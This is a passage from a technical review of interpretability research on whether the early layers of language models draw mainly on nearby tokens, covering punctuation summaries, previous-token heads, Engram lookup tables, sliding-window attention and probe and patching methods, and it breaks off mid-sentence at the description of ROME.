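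Some resting positions form much later. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behave normally up to layer 22 and then become resting positions. In a model like this, truncation might lower similarity in the middle layers for the same reason.

### Commas and full stops as summaries

Punctuation tokens can also carry meaningful information. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The researchers compared the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

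They swapped the value vectors at each statement of preference with those from a story with the opposite preference, and held the attention patterns fixed so that later heads would attend to the same positions. Swapping the whole phrase, including its comma, reduced the difference between the two scores by 75 per cent. Swapping only the words before the comma reduced it by 38 per cent, and swapping only the comma by 37 per cent. Later tokens therefore got about as much information about the preference from the comma as from the words before it.

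Reliance on punctuation grew with distance. In a version with full stops, the researchers added irrelevant text after each preference, such as a description of the person's hat. With no added text, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

Tigges and colleagues found similar behaviour in real film reviews. They took reviews that the model had classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, then removed the direction in the model's states that represents sentiment. Removing it from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much.

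These results support the idea that models store summaries at commas, but they don't show that early layers gather the information over long distances. In "John hates parties," the comma comes right after the words it summarises. A model could gather those words locally, and a much later token could then attend to the comma, which would fit the local-processing hypothesis. The swaps and removals also don't show which layer forms the summary. In a simpler film-review task with GPT-2 Small, Tigges and colleagues identified two heads that write such a summary at the word "movie", both in layer 7 of 12.

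Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, tested the role of punctuation in GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B. They first fine-tuned each model on a reasoning task, with prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they set the states at full stops and question marks to zero to test whether they were necessary. They also set all other states to zero to test whether the punctuation states were enough.

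In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers. In DeepSeek, it was both only in the first layer. In Gemma, it was not both in any layer, though it was sufficient in three later layers. Finding that one model stores information at punctuation is therefore weak evidence that another does.

The GPT-2 result is also weaker evidence about summaries than it seems. The question mark alone was sufficient in the last five layers, but it is the last token of the prompt, where the model presumably reads out its answer. The state at that token would be sufficient once it contained the answer, even if punctuation had no special role. Full stops by themselves were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

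A more specific test replaced the state at the first full stop with the state from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. Both GPT-2 and DeepSeek gave the other prompt's answer most often when the swap was at layer 4. Swapping the whole first sentence began to lose its effect at the same layer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the first few layers move the sentence's content to its full stop. In GPT-2 this takes about a third of the layers. The sentences are as short as "Dave is nice", so here too the summary covers only nearby words.

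Setting states to zero may have made punctuation look less important in the other two models, DeepSeek and Gemma. The sufficiency test also removes the starting token, and Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that a model can perform very badly without the high values stored there. DeepSeek and Gemma could fail for that reason even if their full stops contained all the facts. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that larger context windows or differences in training might explain the contrast, but they call their interpretations speculative.

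### Reading everything to find the previous token

Some heads in the first layers of GPT-2 Small attend almost evenly to all the preceding text. Later heads probably use this output for a local task, finding the previous token.

GPT-2 Small's main previous-token heads, in layers 2 to 4, don't rely only on comparing position vectors to find the previous token. Replacing the position vectors with averages over groups of ten neighbouring positions leaves the heads attending much as before, and the model can still repeat words in the right order. The ten tokens in each group then share a position vector, so the heads must get the exact order from somewhere else.

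The causal mask makes this possible. A head that attends evenly at position $t$ outputs the average $m_t$ of the first $t$ value vectors. At the next position, its output is

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \frac{v_{t+1} - m_t}{t+1}.$$

The average therefore usually shifts a little with every token, even between positions with the same position vector. As the text goes on, the part of the average that comes from position vectors drifts in a regular way, and later heads can use it to determine the order of tokens.

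The previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3 use this order indirectly. They give higher scores to later positions and a lower score to any token that matches the current one. The mask excludes future tokens and the penalty excludes the current token, so the previous token usually gets the highest score. This method works less well when a word occurs twice in a row, because the penalty then applies to the previous token too. A head in layer 4 combines the results of these rougher heads and attends almost exclusively to the previous token.

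Preventing every fifth token from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 stops the layer 4 head from attending correctly at those tokens, which supports part of this account. But the intervention also disables the previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3, so it doesn't show what the evenly attending heads contribute by themselves.

If the account is right, GPT-2's first layers use the whole text partly to determine which tokens are adjacent. The account would also help explain why Busigin and Pinter found that models with learned positions take more layers to assemble words than models with rotary encoding.

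### Language, topic and a partner's expertise

Heads that attend evenly could also collect information about a whole document, such as its language or topic. Google DeepMind's team didn't test whether early layers detect the language. Evidence from single neurons is mixed. GPT-2 Small has first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of the text, but Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons mostly in the middle layers of Pythia models.

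A few tokens can be enough to identify a property of a whole document. Suppose, for illustration, that each token of a French text is on average twice as likely in French as in English, and that the tokens provide independent evidence. Ten tokens then favour French by about 1,000 to 1. If each token favours one topic over another by only 1.1 to 1, ten tokens give odds of 2.6 to 1, while 100 give almost 14,000 to 1. An early layer that identifies the language may therefore be using local wording, but one that identifies a subtle topic probably needs distant text.

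Early sentiment signals can be misleading. Tigges and colleagues found that a single direction already separated positive from negative words after the first layer of GPT-2 Small. At that point, "fail" in "You never fail" was still classed as negative, and it became positive only after several more layers. The early signal came from the word itself and did not yet reflect "never", the word before it.

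*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) claims to find an early document-level signal in conversation. Okamoto and Sarti had Llama 3.3 70B play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues. They made each speaker a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, but told the model never to state credentials. They read the model's state at every fourth layer just before it wrote its next turn, and trained probes on these states to identify the partner's level.

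The probes were most accurate at layer 8 of 80, at 79 per cent, and fell to near chance (25 per cent) by layer 40. A classifier based on surface features of the text reached 32 per cent. The speaker's own level, which the speaker's instructions described, remained readable at every layer.

To find out when the model uses the information, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise. They patched in the difference between the two states at one layer and measured what fraction of it reached a probe at the last layer. The fraction was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Patches in the late layers also changed about a third of the five most likely next words, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. They conclude that the model represents the partner's expertise well before using it.

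The rise is partly an effect of the method. A patch shortly before the readout leaves few layers to alter it, so its effect will approach 1 whatever the state represents. The readout is also a probe for the partner's level, and by the last layer that probe is barely better than chance. If the patch changes only the final position, later heads can reread the original partner's words and overwrite it, as may have happened with the early patches in Variengien and Winsor's experiment. The early state could then contain relevant information that later heads can also get from those words.

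The early peak rests on only 56 examples, two from each dialogue, and Okamoto and Sarti say that its exact layer and turn are uncertain. Because of how they paired the speakers, a probe that read only the speaker's own level could also guess the partner's correctly in 24 of the 56 cases. This is 43 per cent, well above 25 per cent but far short of 79 per cent.

Okamoto and Sarti take the weak surface baseline as evidence that the early signal is more than lexical. But a transformer's state after eight layers contains much more information about wording than a few surface features do. A professor's turn might end with a pointed objection and a student's with a basic question, and only a few formatting tokens separate those last words from the position where the probe reads the state. The probe might therefore need only the end of the partner's latest turn. Cutting each dialogue down to that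 turn's last ten tokens and applying the same layer 8 probe would test this. If accuracy stayed near 79 per cent, the signal would be local. A sharp drop would be the clearest evidence so far that early layers gather content from distant text, and not just positions or repetitions.

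## Models built with local lookup or short attention windows

If the early layers of an ordinary transformer use much of their capacity to combine neighbouring tokens, a model that is given those combinations directly should be able to use its early layers for other work. Several groups have built such models since January 2026. Other researchers have limited how far back some layers can attend, to test whether the model performs worse.

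### Looking up the last three tokens

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a module that looks up the last few tokens in a very large table and adds the result to the residual stream. The researchers, from Peking University and DeepSeek, argue that ordinary models waste their early layers rebuilding information that a fixed table could store. Their example is how a model gradually recognizes Diana in "Diana, Princess of Wales".

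The module first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent. Write $x'_t$ for the merged token at position $t$. The module then forms the pair and the triple of tokens that end there,

$$g_{t,n} = (x'_{t-n+1}, \dots, x'_t), \qquad n = 2, 3.$$

There are about $10^{15}$ possible triples, far too many for each to have its own row in a table. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a sequence of tokens into a row number, and accepts that many triples share a row. It has eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table, and two triples that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in all eight. If $\varphi_{n,k}$ is the $k$-th hash function for sequences of length $n$ and $E_{n,k}$ is its table, the module retrieves

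$$e_{t,n,k} = E_{n,k}\big[\varphi_{n,k}(g_{t,n})\big]$$

and joins the 16 rows end to end into one memory vector $e_t$. The model learns the contents of the tables in training. The memory vector depends on three tokens and nothing else.

Wider context comes in through a gate, which compares the memory with the current state $h_t$:

$$k_t = W_K e_t, \qquad v_t = W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

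RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The module adds $\alpha_t v_t$ to the residual stream, together with a correction that a short convolution computes from the gated values at positions $t$, $t-3$, $t-6$ and $t-9$. The layer's attention and MLPs then run as usual. (The models in the paper keep four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate.)

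If each word and the comma in "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one token, the module uses the pair "of wales" and the triple "princess of wales" to look up 16 rows at "Wales". The gate compares the key from these rows with the state at "Wales", and Cheng and colleagues show that it opens strongly where "Princess of Wales" is complete. "Diana" is outside the triple, so the lookup at "Wales" can supply the title but not the person. The convolution can add what the module looked up three tokens earlier, at the comma, where the pair was "diana ,". Otherwise the name has to come through attention, as in any other model.

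The gate can respond to very small parts of the state. If we ignore the learned scales in RMSNorm, the input to $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine between $h_t$ and $k_t$. In the paper's largest models, $d$ is 2,560, so a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of about 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives about 0.07. A component with 0.25% of the state's squared length could therefore open or close the gate. An early state could look almost entirely local in a truncation experiment and still contain enough distant context to control the lookup.

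### The matched comparison

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. Both models had 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active for each token. The researchers trained both on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The baseline had 72 routed experts per layer. The Engram model had 55, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for memory at layers 2 and 15.

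| Test | Baseline | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on validation text (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| PopQA, facts about little-known subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH, varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

With the tables, the score on BBH, which tests reasoning, rose by five points, while the score on PopQA, which tests factual recall, hardly changed. If the tables only stored additional facts, PopQA should have improved more than BBH. The results fit the idea that the lookup saves the other layers some work.

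In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the lookup tables took up 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. The loss rose again when the tables took a larger share, so lookup can replace only part of what the experts do.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether Engram helps the early layers get further in their processing. They used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer, then measured its KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) from the model's final prediction. The divergence was lower with Engram, most clearly in the early layers. This may simply be because pairs and triples of tokens are good predictors of the next token by themselves. A table row could just raise the probability of the tokens that usually follow "Princess of Wales", which would lower the divergence even if the model had not combined any tokens.

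Their second measurement avoids the output step. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs, in this case the last tokens of names. For layer $j$ of the Engram model, they took the five most similar baseline layers $i$ and averaged their numbers, weighted by the similarity $S_{i,j}$:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i S_{i,j}\, i}{\sum_i S_{i,j}}.$$

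Layer 5 of the Engram model matched about layer 12 of the baseline. The average used for this match is biased near the ends of a network, since layer 1 would match about layer 3 even if the two models were identical, but this bias can't explain a shift of seven layers at layer 5. The estimate of 12 is still rough because neighbouring middle layers can be very similar. The result also applies only to names, where a lookup should help most.

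The long-context results are the most relevant to distant text. Cheng and colleagues extended both models to 32,768 tokens, using an earlier checkpoint of the Engram model chosen so that its loss before the extension matched the baseline's. The Engram checkpoint scored 97.0 per cent, against the baseline's 84.2, on finding several facts hidden in a long text (multi-query needle-in-a-haystack). It scored 87.2 against 77.0 on tracing chains of variable assignments, but did slightly worse on finding a single hidden fact, with 97.6 against 100.

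Cheng and colleagues conclude that the lookup takes over local dependencies and frees attention for the rest of the text. The test scores support this only indirectly, because they don't measure where the model attends. The table could also have improved retrieval by giving names and phrases more distinctive states, which later heads could find more easily.

What the comparison implies about ordinary models is more limited still. A lookup would also help early layers that gathered the topic of the page alongside their local work, so the gains fit the local-processing hypothesis without showing that early layers do only local work. Truncating prompts in both models would be informative. If Engram frees its early layers to use distant text, removing that text should change their states more than it changes the baseline's. (The comparison would need the absolute size of the change, because the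 vectors from the table are local and would raise the cosine.)

### Where the lookup works best

If early layers rebuild local patterns, the lookup should help most when it comes before they have finished. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters by varying the position of a single Engram module from layer 1 to layer 12. The loss was 1.808 without the module and 1.770 with it at layer 2, the best position. The benefit shrank as the module moved deeper. Two half-sized modules at layers 2 and 6 reduced the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

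The module also worked better at layer 2 than at layer 1, even though placing it at layer 1 could save more work. The module comes before the layer's attention, so at layer 1 the state is still the embedding of the current token, and the gate has no information beyond the three tokens of the lookup. Cheng and colleagues infer that the gate needs one round of attention to filter retrieved rows by whether they suit the context. That context may be only a few tokens long, so the result doesn't show that the gate needs distant text. They also attribute the weaker result at layer 1 to the parallel residual streams, which have not yet become different enough to need separate gates.

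The other component tests suggest that short patterns matter most. Removing the separate gates, the gating itself or the merging of similar tokens hurt the model most, while removing the convolution had little effect. Including four-token sequences without increasing the total table size made the model slightly worse, probably because it left less room for the more frequent pairs and triples.

Two later studies didn't find that the earliest layers are best. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, built a variant that stores each sequence as a combination of shared vectors, with a separate gate for each vector. In a 24-layer model with 340 million parameters, performance generally improved as they moved the module from the earliest layers towards the middle, and they settled on layers 10 and 12. Their gates make finer choices than Engram's single gate, so having more context in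 the hidden state may matter more than acting early. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), found no depth that was clearly best for their own n-gram layer.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues also trained their own version of the original Engram. It gave almost no benefit to a backbone of 1 billion parameters, although its tables added another 2 billion. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, was 15.60 with the module and 15.57 without it. Accuracy on the hardest of three retrieval tests fell from 25.7 to 16.6 per cent. If this version also used layers 10 and 12, the default in their experiments, it was too deep in the network to replace much of the early layers' computation, and the poor result would fit the earlier sweep. However, these are small models, and their retrieval scores vary a lot between configurations.

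### What the gate responds to

DeepSeek now uses Engram in a large released model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 40 layers, with 552 billion parameters in its backbone and another 196 billion in Engram. The Engram modules are in the second and fifteenth layers, look up sequences of two to four tokens, and have no convolution.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded these gates in *Let the Gate Decide* to help compress the tables. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the pair ending at "The" is very common, and the gate there is only 0.035. *The Pianoplayers* is a little-known novel, and the model splits the second word of its title into "Pian", "opl" and "ayers". The gate is between 0.20 and 0.26 at these three tokens, the highest values in the question. For pairs in the second layer, table rows that occur over 1,000 times in a sample of text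 served 32 per cent of the lookups but accounted for only 3.8 per cent of their estimated importance. The module therefore contributes most at names and rare words, which earlier studies found that early layers assemble from their tokens.

In the recordings, a given row's gate strength varied more in a middle layer, the fifteenth, than in an early one, the second. In the fifteenth layer, the row for "a good" had a combined gate strength of 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". Chen and colleagues measured this variation as the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of each row's gate strength. In reading-comprehension passages, the typical ratio was 4.3 in the fifteenth layer and 2.0 in the second. On other English text, the ratios were 8.8 and 2.1.

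The model thus treats the same pair of tokens more uniformly in its early layers, as one would expect if early states depend less on context. Some of the remaining variation is also local, because the key combines the pair with the three- and four-token sequences that end at the same place. Either of the two tokens before the pair can therefore change the gate even if the state stays the same. However, part of the difference between early and later layers comes from this model's architecture, since the first two layers cannot attend to the whole text.

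### Does the model retrieve anything?

Cheng and colleagues switched the lookup off after training to see what depended on it. The 27-billion-parameter model kept only 29 per cent of its performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Chen and colleagues did the same to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and its accuracy on PopQA fell by 36.8 points, from about 52.4.

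These losses come from models that were trained with the tables and could store facts in them, so they don't show where a model without tables would have stored the same facts. Removing a component that the rest of the model adapted to during training can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to what the component stores, as the deletion of first layers showed.

In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram, a lookup-table module, to a model that generates images as a sequence of 256 tokens. None of the versions with Engram produced better images than the plain model. Switching the module off in a trained model raised FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 4.89 to 115. Yet a constant gate of 0.10 worked slightly better than the learned one, and looking up tokens from a different image changed the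 predictions far less than destroying the table did. A model trained with a fixed table of random numbers had an FID only 0.10 worse than one with a learned table. They conclude that the benefit comes mostly from having an extra path through the network.

However, a random table still gives each sequence of tokens its own code, and later layers could learn what each code stands for. The result with random numbers therefore shows that the tables don't need learned contents, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses them to recognise sequences. The experiment with tokens from other images is stronger evidence against recognition.

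The case for retrieval is stronger for text. When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 6.24 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA subjects and 1.51 on the most popular quarter. An extra path whose contents didn't matter would not explain why rare facts suffer most. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) gave a small model the tables of a larger one, and the small model could use them. A control that looked up single tokens gained nothing, so the benefit came from sequences of several tokens. Training a language model with a fixed random table would show how much of the gain depends on learned contents.

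### Other sources of local patterns

*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses lookup tables whose keys the model computes from its own states. The module turns each state into a string of bits, divides the string into groups of four, and uses the groups from the last two or three positions as addresses. A 24-layer model with 2 billion parameters averaged 51.5 per cent on five benchmarks without lookup, 52.3 with Engram and 52.9 with Lngram. CKA showed a shift of two to three layers in the middle of the model, much smaller than Engram's shift of seven layers at layer 5, though the models and training differ.

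Zheng and colleagues then removed one layer to test the saving in depth directly. The 23-layer model with Lngram averaged 52.1 per cent, above the complete model without it. It did worse on two of the five benchmarks, and on one of them, MMLU, all the models scored near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The result therefore supports a saving of about one layer for some tasks. It is weaker evidence about locality than Engram's results, because Lngram computes its keys from states that may already contain information from distant text, so an address that spans three positions may depend on more than three tokens.

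*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) modifies an already trained model without training it further. At a few layers, it adds the average embedding of the last two tokens and that of the last three. Each average is first multiplied by its cosine similarity with the current state, or by zero if the cosine is negative. The average score across ten benchmarks rose in all six models tested, by 0.98 to 1.72 points.

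An average of embeddings contains no facts about a name and doesn't preserve the order of its tokens, so scores on PopQA rose by at most 0.30 points. At the two layers where Qu and colleagues add the averages in Qwen3-8B, the averages had cosines of 0.312 and 0.137 with the states, compared with 0.172 and 0.084 for averages from shuffled positions. But each average includes the current token, whose embedding is already in the residual stream. Adding only the current token would show whether the neighbours contribute anything.

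The two models in *Think Twice* (2026) had Engram-style lookup from layer 2, but the gate almost closed during training, so the models largely stopped using the lookup tables. After the final stage, the gate's value was at most 0.0141, and the developers removed the tables from the released versions. They suggest that the tables were redundant. The two layers before the lookup already combine neighbouring tokens through convolutions over four tokens.

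If this explanation is right, it would be good evidence that lookup and early layers do the same job. But the developers also say that the lookup was noisy and that the models added this noise to four residual streams in two passes, which could also have closed the gate. A lookup can still help in some models with convolutions. The Qwen model has similar short convolutions before its n-gram layer, yet its developers kept the tables, and larger tables continued to lower the loss.

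### How far stacked windows reach

Sliding-window attention limits a head to the most recent $w$ tokens, including the current one, so it can attend at most $w-1$ tokens back. As with learned spans, these distances add up across layers. If $R_\ell$ is the greatest distance from which text can affect a state after layer $\ell$, then

$$R_\ell = R_{\ell-1} + (w-1), \qquad R_0 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_L = L\,(w-1).$$

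Three layers with a 128-token window can reach back $3 \times 127 = 381$ tokens. In the dinner sentence, one such layer could attend directly from "Jordan" to "statistics".

This is an upper limit, because a token 381 places back can have an effect only if a head in every layer attends to the far edge of its window. If each layer averaged evenly over its window, that token would receive one two-millionth of the total weight, and all tokens more than 300 places back would together receive about 4 per cent. Heads that favour nearby tokens would give these distant tokens less weight.

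Even so, these windows are much too wide to test a boundary of ten tokens. To keep three layers within ten tokens, a model would need a window of four, which lets them reach back nine tokens. If a model works well with windows of 128 tokens, its windowed layers don't need direct access to text hundreds or thousands of tokens away.

A shortcut in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suggests that these relays matter little when the model has another route to distant text. Every layer has a sliding window, and all but the first two also attend to a compressed version of the whole text. When the system resumes a saved conversation, it keeps the compressed text but has to recompute the window states. Recomputing them exactly would require going back one window per layer. DeepSeek goes back only one window in total and reports a negligible loss in performance.

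### Which layers get the long range

In *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, Rae and Razavi (2020) tested how the placement of long-range layers affects performance. They used Transformer-XL, a model that stores states from earlier text at every layer so that later text can attend to them. The model did about as well with only a sixth of these long-range memories, though its performance depended on which layers kept them. Limiting the range of attention in the lower layers improved performance. This agrees with the learned attention spans, where the lowest layers kept the shortest range allowed.

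The Qwen team compared three versions of a 28-layer model with 25 billion parameters. In the first, all layers attended to the whole text. In the second, three of every four layers had a window of 128 tokens. In the third, those layers used Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that compresses all the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. Over nine benchmarks, the full-attention version averaged 49.9 per cent, the windowed version 51.2 per cent and the Gated DeltaNet version 53.8 per cent. The windowed version beat full attention on seven of the nine but did worse on both mathematics tests.

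Most of the layers therefore don't need direct access to distant text. But the local layers are spread evenly through the network, so the comparison doesn't test whether early layers need distant text less than later ones. A better test would compare models with the same number of full-attention layers, placed all near the bottom, all in the middle or all near the top. The third version performed best and became the basis of the released model. Its first layers can receive distant text in compressed form.

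DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes closer to the hypothesis because its first two layers use only sliding-window attention, so they can't draw on text more than two windows back. These layers make up just 5 per cent of the model's depth. The model was trained with this restriction and is still competitive, which shows that a model can perform well without access to distant text in its first two layers. It doesn't show whether an unrestricted model would use that access.

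Developers also consider efficiency when deciding where to place a lookup module. The rows it needs depend only on the tokens, so a system can fetch them from slower memory while the first layers are running. Placing the module at layer 2 rather than at the input leaves time for this.

| Design | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engram, 12-layer model (Cheng and colleagues) | Layer 2, or layers 2 and 6 | Tested, with layer 2 the best single position |
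| FactorEngram (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) | Layers 10 and 12 of 24 | Tested, with the middle better than the earliest layers |
| N-gram layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Layer 2 | Tested without a clear winner, then chosen to allow early fetching |
| Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Second and fifteenth of 40 layers | Chosen to balance memory between groups of processors |
| Long-range memory in Transformer-XL (Rae and Razavi) | A sixth of the original memories | Tested, with a shorter range in lower layers an improvement |
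| Full attention in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | One layer in four | Chosen as a balance of quality and cost |

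## What this means for locating a computation

To find the part of a model that does a particular job, researchers have to choose prompts, token positions and layers. If early states depend mostly on recent tokens, some of these choices become easier. But ordinary models are not strictly local even in their first layers, so researchers need to test each shortcut on the task they are studying.

### Shortcuts and their checks

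As a shortcut, a researcher studying 10,000 names can collect early states by running each name alone after the start token instead of writing a paragraph around it. To check this, they can run a few hundred of the names in real paragraphs, replace the early state at the last name token with the one from the short prompt, and let the model continue. If the model's answers change, the state from the short prompt lacks something that later layers use. High cosine similarity between the two states isn't enough, because a tiny component of a state can control what happens later. In models with learned positions, the name must also keep its position number. Punctuation and common words are poor candidates for this shortcut because their early states change most when the earlier text is removed.

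When tracing a circuit, a researcher can also drop early connections from distant tokens. Google DeepMind's team deleted all connections from the text before an athlete's name after finding that their readout worked on bare names. The researcher can check this step by restoring the connections and seeing whether the task score rises. It is also worth replacing each dropped connection with its average value and, separately, with its value from another prompt. If the score drops only with values from other prompts, the connection can still affect the answer.

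The last token of a person's name is the natural place to look for what a model has recalled about them. For much of their project, the Google DeepMind team trained a logistic regression probe there, which is quicker than deriving a readout from an attention head's weights but easier to overfit. They also suggest deriving a readout from every head and keeping the most accurate, though with over a thousand heads in Pythia 2.8B, one could be accurate by chance. One check is that the readout should be less accurate at the other name tokens, though this may not hold for long names. Another is to swap only the parts of the activations along the probe's directions between two athletes, which should swap the model's answers. If it doesn't, the probe has found information that the model does not use in that form.

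For properties that depend on the whole text, such as its topic or the writer's attitude, the search should start in later layers. Busigin and Pinter found that the depth at which models assemble tokens into words varies a lot between models, so it is safer to measure where this ends in the model under study and start there. Skipping the earlier layers doesn't work if a probe on them does much better with the full text than with only the last ten tokens.

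### When an early probe reads word choice

Suppose a probe on layer 2 recognises legal contracts with 98 per cent accuracy. The probe may be relying on vocabulary, since contracts use different words from other documents, and even a state that contains only its own token reflects this. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the early layers represent the type of document.

Averaging makes the problem worse. Say that states from contracts and from other texts differ along the probe's direction by $\delta = 0.2$ standard deviations, only because some words are more common in contracts. If the states are normally distributed and independent, a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies an average of $n$ states with accuracy

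$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 54 per cent for one token and 98 per cent for 400. (Words in a real text are not independent, so the gain would be smaller.) No state in this example contains anything about any other token.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) compared biology articles with other Wikipedia text by averaging final-layer states over blocks of up to 1,024 tokens. Averaging suits their purpose of measuring how far apart the topics lie, but it could not show that any single state represents the topic.

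A better test inserts the same neutral passage of ten or more tokens into contracts and other documents, and applies the probe only at the passage's last token. The local text is then identical, so any remaining accuracy must come from earlier text. Accuracy near chance would mean the probe had relied on local words. Unlike truncation, this test keeps the rest of the document in place. It would also suit the early-layer probe in Llama 3.3 70B for a conversation partner's expertise.

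### Two people called Michael Jordan

An experiment based on the dinner example could look for where a model determines which Michael Jordan a text refers to when the only clue is fifty tokens before "Jordan". The following design uses Pythia 2.8B because the athlete circuit gives some idea of what its layers do with names.

The researcher writes two versions of a text that differ in one word. One mentions a dinner for people who work in statistics, the other a dinner for people who work in basketball. Neutral sentences about the food and the weather follow, and both versions end with "Michael Jordan is closely associated with the University of". The statistician taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and the player attended the University of North Carolina. The score is therefore

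$$m = z_{\text{California}} - z_{\text{North}},$$

where $z$ is the model's output score for each next token. Neither answer repeats the clue, so a head that merely copies earlier words can't produce it.

Before looking inside the model, the researcher has to check that $m$ is clearly higher in the statistics version. If it isn't, Pythia may have learned only about the player, and the researcher needs a larger model. The researcher also runs both versions with an obscure name, such as "Peter Jordan". If $m$ changes just as much, the model may associate statistics with California without identifying anyone.

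The useful positions are the clue word, the full stop after it, "Michael", "Jordan" and the final "of". The first layers to compare are layer 1, where the athlete circuit has combined "Michael" and "Jordan"; layer 6, where it has mostly identified the sport; and layer 16, where an attention head reads the sport out. Layer 10 adds a point between 6 and 16, and layer 24 adds one after 16. The researcher can then test every layer around any sudden change.

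A context must be at least 51 tokens long, counting "Jordan" itself, to include the clue. Truncating the context to 2, 10, 50 and 60 tokens therefore adds the name, the nearby words, the neutral text and the clue in turn. The two versions are identical up to length 50, so any change between 10 and 50 comes from the neutral text. If the middle-layer state from the bare name is much closer to the basketball version than to the statistics version, the model probably starts with the famous Jordan. If it is about equally close to both, the name may produce a combination of the two men.

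**The patching test.** The researcher runs the basketball version but replaces the state at one position, after layer $\ell$, with the state from the statistics version. The share of the difference that this restores is

$$f(\ell) = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{basketball}}}{m_{\text{statistics}} - m_{\text{basketball}}}.$$

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The patch at "Jordan" works by about layer 3 | The clue reaches the name early, against the local-processing hypothesis |
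| The patch at "Jordan" fails up to layer 6 and works by layer 16 | The clue takes effect at the name after most of the early lookup |
| The patch never works at "Jordan" but works at "of" in later layers | The model chooses between the two men at the end of the prompt |
| The patch works at the full stop after the clue, in layers where it fails at "Jordan" | The full stop stores the clue for later tokens |

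If a patch to "Jordan" at an early layer fails, the result is ambiguous, because heads in later layers could read "basketball" again and overwrite the patch. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with the clue sentence hidden from "Jordan" and all later tokens in every layer after the patch, and compare the result with an unpatched run under the same mask.

Even a successful patch doesn't show that the model has identified a person by that layer, because the state might contain only the topic, which later layers then use to identify the person. The obscure name can help distinguish these two cases. The researcher takes the difference between the states at "Jordan" in the two "Peter Jordan" texts and adds it to the state at "Jordan" in the basketball version about Michael. This difference should represent the topic without any facts about Michael Jordan. If adding it changes the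 answer, the model has not yet identified the person at that layer. If only the full patch from the statistics version changes the answer, the model probably has. The layer where adding the topic difference stops changing the answer is then the best estimate of where the model identifies the person, provided that the same pattern appears for other shared names and with a question about a different fact.

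A late result would not prove that distance caused the delay. To test this, the researcher moves the clue to five tokens before "Jordan" and repeats the experiment. If the patch starts to work several layers earlier, distance contributed to the delay. If it starts to work at the same layer, the model needs that depth to tell namesakes apart, wherever the clue is.

### From finding a fact to changing it

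It seems natural to edit a fact in the layer where a model looks it up. Meng and colleagues used their causal tracing results to choose a layer for ROME, a method that changes the output matrix $W$ of one MLP. Let $k$ be the vector that this matrix receives at the end of the subject's name, and $v$ the output that would lead the model to give the new answer. ROME replaces $W$ with

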